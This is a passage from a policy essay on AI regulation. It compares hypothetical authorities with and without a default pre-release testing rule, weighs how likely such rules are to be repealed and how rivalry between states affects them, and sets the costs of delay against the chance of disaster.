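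Suppose neither authority votes for three years, and developers release nine models in that time. The seventh can help an amateur break into the control systems of power stations. Arden's authority had seen signs of this ability in the sixth model, but the evidence was mixed, so it asked for another report. The seventh model came out before the authority met again. In Belmont, testers had 60 days to find the problem and hold the model back, and nobody had to predict which model would be dangerous.

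Belmont's protection delayed eight harmless models by two months each, along with whatever good they could do. The testers might also have missed the fault, leaving Belmont with the delay, no added safety and perhaps misplaced confidence. Inaction could still be a mistake in Belmont. If the eighth model were complex enough to need 120 days of testing, the authority would have to vote to tighten, and its members would have the same reasons to delay as those in Arden. A positive neutral rate for banks has the same limit.

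The obvious objection is that Belmont's authority can vote to cut the rule. Companies will press for relief, and probably nobody will press as hard for longer tests. Suppose the yearly chance of a vote for testing in Arden is 10%, and the yearly chance of a vote against it in Belmont is 30%. Leaving aside later reversals, the chance that each country has the rule after three years is:

- Arden: 1 − 0.9³ = 27%
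- Belmont: 0.7³ = 34%

Most of Belmont's advantage has disappeared. If relaxing the rule required four votes out of five and a published explanation, and this reduced the yearly chance of relaxing it to 5%, there would be an 86% chance that Belmont still had the rule. The default matters much more when it is hard to change, but Belmont would also find it hard to get rid of a bad rule.

The objection has plenty of support. Britain's plans to cut permanent capital requirements are a recent case in finance, and Mehta gives others from AI. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pausing in some circumstances, but a 2026 rewrite replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked by the next president. Both were easier to remove than a law, because a company can rewrite its own policy and a president can revoke an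 order without Congress.

One of Mehta's safeguards would weaken a standing rule. To prevent a government from abusing the coordinator's powers, Mehta proposes sunset clauses, which would end the scheme unless the legislature renewed it. This is a sensible protection, but it would put Belmont in Arden's position at every renewal date, because the requirement would end if the legislature did nothing. The Federal Reserve's buffer would similarly lapse unless renewed.

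### Rivalry between states

Bremmer and Suleyman also give the main argument against their own plan. The American and Chinese governments both see AI as a contest whose winner will gain a decisive advantage, and each would regard a pause as unilateral disarmament. From this point of view, an authority that slows its own country's developers does harm, no matter how well it resists pressure from lobbyists and elections.

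Financial regulation gives only limited reason to expect countries to cooperate on AI. China, Russia and the United States are all listed as members of the Financial Stability Board, and governments can enforce each other's requirements, as the buffer's reciprocity rule shows. But Britain benefits from requiring its banks to hold more capital whatever other countries do, because those banks are more likely to survive a crash. By contrast, a country that slows its AI developers remains exposed to models built elsewhere and may fall behind a military rival.

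The difference is smaller for resilience measures. A country that makes its developers secure their models against theft, including by rivals, or makes its power companies fix their software, is safer even if no other country does the same. The argument from rivalry is therefore strongest against limits on training and weakest against security rules, so it does not rule out every use of the financial-stability model.

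Those who think cooperation is possible can point to OpenAI, which in May 2026 supported a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). But a company can endorse such a body without giving up much, and China might not accept American leadership. An effective agreement would also need a way to check that neither side was cheating. Bremmer and Suleyman suggest monitoring chips and data centres, which are easier to find than software, though counting chips would not show exactly what they were being used to train.

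### What restraint would cost

Others object that restraint would do more harm than good even if there were no rivals, because slower AI development would mean slower progress in medicine, science and ordinary work. Like the benefits of preventing a crisis, these losses would be spread widely and hard to see, so a regulator who feared blame for accidents might tighten too much. This reverse of inaction bias is a real possibility for an authority whose standing rule blocks every release until someone approves it.

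Regulation would have drawbacks besides delay. Mehta warns that expensive requirements could protect large companies from smaller competitors, and proposes lighter rules for small developers. Mehta also sees abuse by the state as a serious limitation of any central coordinator. A government with detailed reports on every leading model could use them for surveillance, demand backdoors into the systems or punish companies that had fallen out of favour.

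Whether a rule's benefits exceed these costs depends mostly on the size of the disaster it might prevent. Suppose new AI systems would raise annual output by 2%, and a rule delays them by six months. The delay costs 1% of one year's GDP. If the disaster would cost 30% of a year's GDP, the figure used earlier for a financial crisis, the rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 3.3 percentage points. If the disaster would cost ten years' GDP, the rule is worthwhile if it reduces the chance by more than 0.1 points. Someone who puts the total chance of such a disaster below 0.1% should reject the rule, because even eliminating the risk would save less than the delay costs.

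Bank regulators have estimates of the cost and frequency of past crises, yet they still disagree about how much capital banks should hold. An AI authority would have much less evidence about how costly or frequent AI crises might be, so its members could reasonably vote in opposite ways even if they agreed on the cost of a six-month delay.
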